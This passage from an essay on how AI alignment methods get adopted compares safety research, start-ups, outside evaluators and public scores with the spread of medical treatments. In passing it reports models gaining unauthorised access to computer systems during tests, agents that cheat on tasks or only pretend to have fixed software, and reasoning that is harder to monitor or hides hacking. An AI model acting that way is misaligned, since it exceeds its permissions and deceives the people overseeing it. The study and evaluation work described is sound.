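Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work within 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that developers increasingly have to explain publicly why a model misbehaved. Some monitors that Anthropic routinely uses now build on the new tools, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

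Interpretability looks more like a treatment in early trials than a proven generic drug that nobody promotes. A commercial champion might have funded faster research, but would have had little to promote to developers before about 2025.

### Does profit decide what companies study?

Commercial incentives can influence what alignment researchers work on, before there is any method to adopt. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that this is happening. They collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

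The companies' papers increasingly focused on aligning models and testing them before release. Only 4% dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed products, such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, false statements and copyright. Research on ethics and bias now came only from the universities. Strauss and colleagues think companies have an economic reason to avoid these topics, because the findings could hurt sales or lead to regulation.

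Their data only partly fit that explanation. Universities have no AI products to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same high-stakes problems. Safety papers also made up about 18% of the companies' generative AI research, compared with 13% of the universities'. The count excludes the safety reports that companies publish with new models, which include some testing of finished products. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help sort papers by title and abstract.

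The category of alignment research is also broad enough to include RLHF and other training that makes models more pleasant to use, so a growing share of alignment papers could reflect product development, concern about safety, or both. The study therefore can't separate methods that have a commercial champion from those that don't.

Safety researchers have argued on internet forums about whether companies fund interpretability for profit. Some believe that a large share of the safety work at AI companies exists for commercial reasons and does little to reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from people. One researcher sympathetic to this view doubted that companies fund interpretability much more because they expect to profit from it directly. He guessed, partly from personal experience, that less than half of the funding for safety teams focused on takeover risk depends on a direct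 commercial case.

Companies could still gain indirectly. A respected safety team helps to recruit and keep employees who care about safety, and may reduce the cost of complying with regulation. Another participant argued that interpretability teaches skills that ordinary AI engineering also needs, so companies may be glad to sponsor juniors who can later move to commercial projects. In reply, one person suggested that people may choose interpretability because they already like engineering. Another doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers hoping to move them to commercial work, but found it plausible that Anthropic does so for junior posts.

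These are the opinions of people who know the companies, but nobody in the dispute had the budget figures to settle it. If the indirect benefits matter most, a company has reason to employ interpretability researchers and publish their work, but less reason to let their findings delay a product. Using research funding to measure uptake would then overstate it.

### Safety start-ups as champions

A vendor could close that gap between research and use. It needs customers for its method, so it has a reason to turn a research paper into a working tool, demonstrate it to developers and help them when it breaks. It can also serve developers that have no safety researchers of their own. If the tool sells, the income pays for more of this work, whereas Australia's academic detailing service closed when the government withdrew its funding in a single budget.

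Goodfire, an interpretability start-up backed by Anthropic, is the clearest example. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying it in 2026 for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The price suggests that interpretability can have commercial value without being sold to the public. The timing suggests that an urgent problem inside OpenAI created at least as much of the interest as any sales pitch.

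The main objection is that start-ups favour what customers will buy. Within weeks, a developer can see the benefit of a tool that finds bugs or stops hackers. A method that makes a rare disaster less likely may show no visible result for years, and most of the people it protects are not customers. A start-up that begins by selling such a method could gradually move to selling bug-finding or security tools to pay its staff. This is an inference from incentives, since no study has followed safety start-ups to see how their products change.

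Vendors also have a reason to be optimistic about their own methods. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the outlook for interpretability is far better than many researchers feared. Researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make individual neurons hard to understand. Cammarata blames design flaws in an early image model, and reports that with ordinary improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in this work during the talks.

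The hypothesis may well be right, and a company with money at stake may test it faster than a university would. But developers need someone other than the vendor to check it, as doctors did with celecoxib. Uptake could also fall if one developer bought the leading vendor of a method, because other developers might lose access to the tools or might not want to show a competitor the inside of their models.

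### When a few developers decide

Two more methods help to separate the effect of commercial value from that of cost. Researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation in May 2023. It trains a model on the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. The French developer Mistral used it in a model released that December. The method reached a product in seven months without a sales force, although it offered developers a cheaper way to do something that already made money.

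The other is a check for misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation looks harmful. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger detector classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. Anthropic had been using the check since June 2026 and described it in October. Zhang and colleagues built on earlier research by others in which models monitored their own behavior.

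| Method | First publication | First public report of use | Cost to the developer | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017 | 2022 | Under 2% of the original computing, plus human raters | High |
| Interpretability | About 2017 | 2025 | Specialist staff and, for some tools, extra copies of the model | Low at first, now rising |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | December 2023 | Less than RLHF | High |
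| Not penalising reasoning | September 2024 | September 2024 | Care in setting up training | None directly |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025 | A line of training instructions | Indirect |
| Self-assessment for misuse | October 2026 (related work earlier) | October 2026, in use since June | A few words of output per response | Indirect |

Commercial value does not predict how quickly methods in this small group were adopted. RLHF made the most money but took five years to come into use, while developers adopted three methods with little or no direct commercial value almost immediately. The effort a method required and its readiness are better predictors. The fast methods required small changes to developers' existing systems, while the slowest needed new science.

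Most of them also came from the companies that first used them. A developer that invents a method already knows the evidence for it, and the method's advocates may work near the people who train the models. A sales force would plausibly matter less under these conditions, but six methods are too few to establish that.

The comparison has a serious weakness because every method in the table reached a deployed model. It omits methods that developers read about and ignored, which are the most likely to have suffered from the lack of a champion. A list of alignment methods with good evidence and no known user would allow a much better test, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

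Expensive methods with no commercial value are the most likely to be on that list. Suppose a method would prevent $10 million of expected harm, and the developer would bear 5% of that harm itself, through lawsuits or lost customers. The method is worth $500,000 to the developer. A purely commercial developer would adopt it if it cost $100,000 but reject it if it cost $1 million, even though the net benefit to everyone would be $9 million. Insurers face the same problem with academic detailing, because much of the saving goes to others. Cheap methods avoid this problem because even a small share of the benefit covers their cost.

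Public failures can give a developer more reason to act, because it then bears a larger share of the harm. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described changes the company had already made to containment and monitoring. The incidents probably hastened these changes, much as the pandemic hastened the use of dexamethasone, but Anthropic may have planned some of them before the incidents.

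### Who could play the academic detailer?

An academic detailer for AI, with no product to sell, would visit developers, learn why they do or don't use a method, and return to see whether anything changed. The closest candidates are the outside evaluators whom developers have begun to invite in.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of that summer's incidents. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that would assess its models from inside the company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

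Evaluators inside a company may be able to ask the people who run the training why they made each decision. Academic detailers lacked this advantage, since they could see which drugs a doctor prescribed but not the reasoning behind each choice. Inside access matters most for practices that leave no trace in the product. For example, an evaluator with enough access could check the training setup to see whether a developer penalised a model's reasoning, which a customer can't tell.

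If METR works with both companies, its staff could notice that one has solved a problem the other still has, but they might not be allowed to share the solution because the methods could be confidential. Their job is also to judge safety, and a developer may speak less openly to someone writing a public report than a doctor would to a visiting pharmacist. Persuading developers to adopt a method would be a new task for these groups, and neither company has announced it as part of the arrangement.

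Goodfire is in a more awkward position than the others. It is now assessing OpenAI, but it sells interpretability, has Anthropic as an investor, and has discussed a sale to OpenAI. It also probably knows more about reading a model's internals than almost any independent group. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, and Goodfire will be a demanding test of them. If Goodfire recommends more interpretability, it may be right, but it would have a commercial interest in the recommendation, as a sales representative does when recommending a good drug.

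A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and publishes advice, has fewer such conflicts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains how developers can tell what their systems are doing, and warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Like the bulletins in the academic detailing trials, a publication can reach everyone cheaply but may change little on its own. AISI can also follow up in person, because it works directly with developers when it tests their models.

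Rival developers could check each other too. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to such an agreement before the run of security incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since been rethinking its safety strategies in response to the fears of employees and others, and the report suggests that reviving the idea could help. A rival has the skill and a strong motive to find weaknesses, but less motive to help fix them. The report also points to employees as another group of champions, since those who threaten to leave or complain can make a method worth adopting even when customers don't ask for it.

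### Public scores

NCQA's public reports on beta-blockers put pressure on American health plans to increase the use of a treatment that few companies were promoting. Something similar may be starting in AI, where the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks.

The tracker is too new to show any effect on sales or training. It could plausibly create demand, because a business that pays an agent to fix its software loses money when the agent only pretends to have fixed it. Gray Swan sells AI security, so it has a reason to make buyers worry about such failures, as drug companies do when they advertise a disease. This may influence which hazards get a score, though it doesn't make the rates wrong. Buyers have less reason to care about a model that harms strangers while doing its job well,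 so a score for that might need a regulator's support.

NCQA tracked whether patients received a particular drug, whereas Gray Swan measures how models behave. With Gray Swan's approach, developers can choose the best method, but an alignment method gets credit only if it improves the score.

A developer under pressure to improve its score could also train against whatever the test measures. Google's accidental penalty reduced mentions of hacking in written reasoning while hacking itself increased, so a tracker that relied on that reasoning would have recorded progress. A score is therefore more useful when the testers check the finished work and keep some scenarios secret.
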